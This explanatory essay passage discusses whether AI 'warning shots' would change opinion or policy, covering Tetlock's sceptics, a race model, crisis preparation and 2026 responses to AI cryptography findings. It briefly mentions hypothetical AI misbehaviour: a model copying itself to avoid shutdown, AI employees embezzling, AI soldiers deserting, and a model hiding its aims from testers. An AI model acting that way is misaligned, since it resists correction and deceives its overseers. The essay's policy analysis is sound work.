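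Some informed sceptics say even a large disaster would hardly change their minds. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. They would raise it to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

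The sceptics were less stubborn in their first answer than they seem. The incidents could cause $10 billion of damage without killing anyone, and a bad hurricane can cause more damage than that. The sceptics may also have expected such incidents to provoke a strong response that made the world safer. And if the catastrophe meant extinction, a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% would add about 12 million expected deaths, which could justify expensive precautions. A laboratory finding would have changed the sceptics' estimates more than a disaster.

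*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, raises the different objection that a warning shot alone wouldn't slow a race between AI developers. Suppose two rivals believe that whichever finishes first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would hurt both equally. Each expects the same loss whoever wins, so learning that the disaster would be ten times worse gives neither a reason to drop out. If one of them thinks its own system has only a 10% chance of causing the disaster, the news gives it more reason to hurry, because losing to a riskier rival has become more dangerous.

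The paper assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but it allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough that regulators made developers pay for the damage they cause, or developers agreed to share the winnings. Frightened voters can push for those changes, so public fear could have a large effect under this model.

### The case for preparing

Other people in AI safety think warning shots are worth planning for. AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, and developers replace them often, so a system might attempt something harmful before it is able to succeed. One contributor to *what are the most plausible ai safety warning shot scenarios* expects AI employees to embezzle money and AI soldiers to desert, and thinks such events will convince most people that there is a serious problem. The Hugging Face break-in supports the prediction that AI systems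 will misbehave better than the prediction that the public will be convinced, since it had no clear effect on public opinion at first.

Defenders of preparation also point out that governments respond to failures more readily than to forecasts. A senator who won't vote for a law to prevent something AI might do in 2030 may vote for it after an AI incident has happened. The government's reaction could be wise, useless or harmful, and people who prepare have a chance to influence which it is.

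*what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* asks for an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The contributor also questions whether the threshold should be that high. If a warning shot has to change the minds of half the sceptics, COVID-19 will probably not qualify as one for worse pandemics, and perhaps nothing ever will. Past mobilisations needed much less. A few committee chairs with a draft bill can be enough if the opposition is frightened or indifferent.

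Some advocates want explanations, draft policies and contacts with journalists ready in advance, because they think the first two or three days determine how people interpret an event. They may overstate the importance of those days. Support for nuclear power fell a second time seven months after Three Mile Island, which suggests that interpretations can change long after the news breaks. Reaching everybody with one explanation may also be impossible. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups get such different information that they now live in different realities.

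Governments have made some preparations for AI crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists AI safety institutes, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and updated national risk registers and emergency plans. Some proposals are "if-then" plans, in which officials agree in advance who will take which steps if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. According to the paper, nobody has systematically worked out what governments would need to be able to do across a wide range of AI crises. Without that work, a frightened legislature would probably turn to the most readily available bill.

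Elmore and the defenders disagree less than their language suggests. She thinks a warning shot will achieve only as much as the groundwork allows, and they want to do that groundwork. They differ in practice on whether campaigners should keep some money and staff in reserve for a sudden opportunity or spend everything on gradual persuasion.

### Acting before the public is afraid

Tetlock's sceptics said that a technical finding would move them more than a disaster, and in 2026 AI companies and the American government both acted on findings of that kind. In April Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations were given access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months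 ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. The restriction was the company's own decision and was fairly short-lived. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

The government went further in response to AI research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. In private conversations that began in the summer, at least three companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, as VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The administration then asked them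 to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and demanding a first look at important findings.

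Public fear can't have caused the pause, because the public didn't yet know about the findings. The NSA didn't warn everyone to upgrade their encryption until 2 December. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

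In December alarm spread from officials and companies to everyone else. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. Officials tried to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes one who said that bank accounts were safe and "People don't need to hoard food." Investors' reactions are a poor guide to how most people felt, but the sequence is closer to Sputnik than to the popular account in which a frightened public pushes a reluctant government.

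On the scale used for the eight harms, a mathematical weakness in encryption would score 0 for both dread and vividness, because it kills nobody and there is nothing to see. It would score 2 for unknown risk, 1 for suddenness, and 2 each for its link to AI and its threat to the nation, for a total of 7, the same as a child's death after chatbot use. The scores may help to predict what would frighten the public, but using them would not have identified the finding that brought in the NSA.

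Encryption had other advantages. An agency with tens of thousands of staff already existed to deal with it, experts could check the mathematics, and officials had a foreign rival in mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

Quiet action has drawbacks, though. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." According to one source, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. A codebreaking agency also has its own reasons to want to see new weaknesses first. And outsiders can't tell whether the administration is blocking the right models. VandeHei reports that it has rejected or pulled back several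 unreleased ones, "like a secret regulatory regime".

It is too early to call this a mobilisation. Geo News says Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government's attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption ultimately failed. The most visible new institution is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October and put under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) says its leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

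Public concern may have played some part in that announcement, which came a few weeks after widely reported warnings from industry figures. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, and both explanations could be true. Days before the announcement, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and reviews of their models. Neither the accord nor the task force involves a new law.

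Officials may find it harder to act on other kinds of technical evidence. If a company reported that its model was hiding its aims from testers, experts would argue about what the test meant, and no foreign government would be to blame. No agency has experience with deceptive AI comparable to the NSA's more than seventy years of studying codes.
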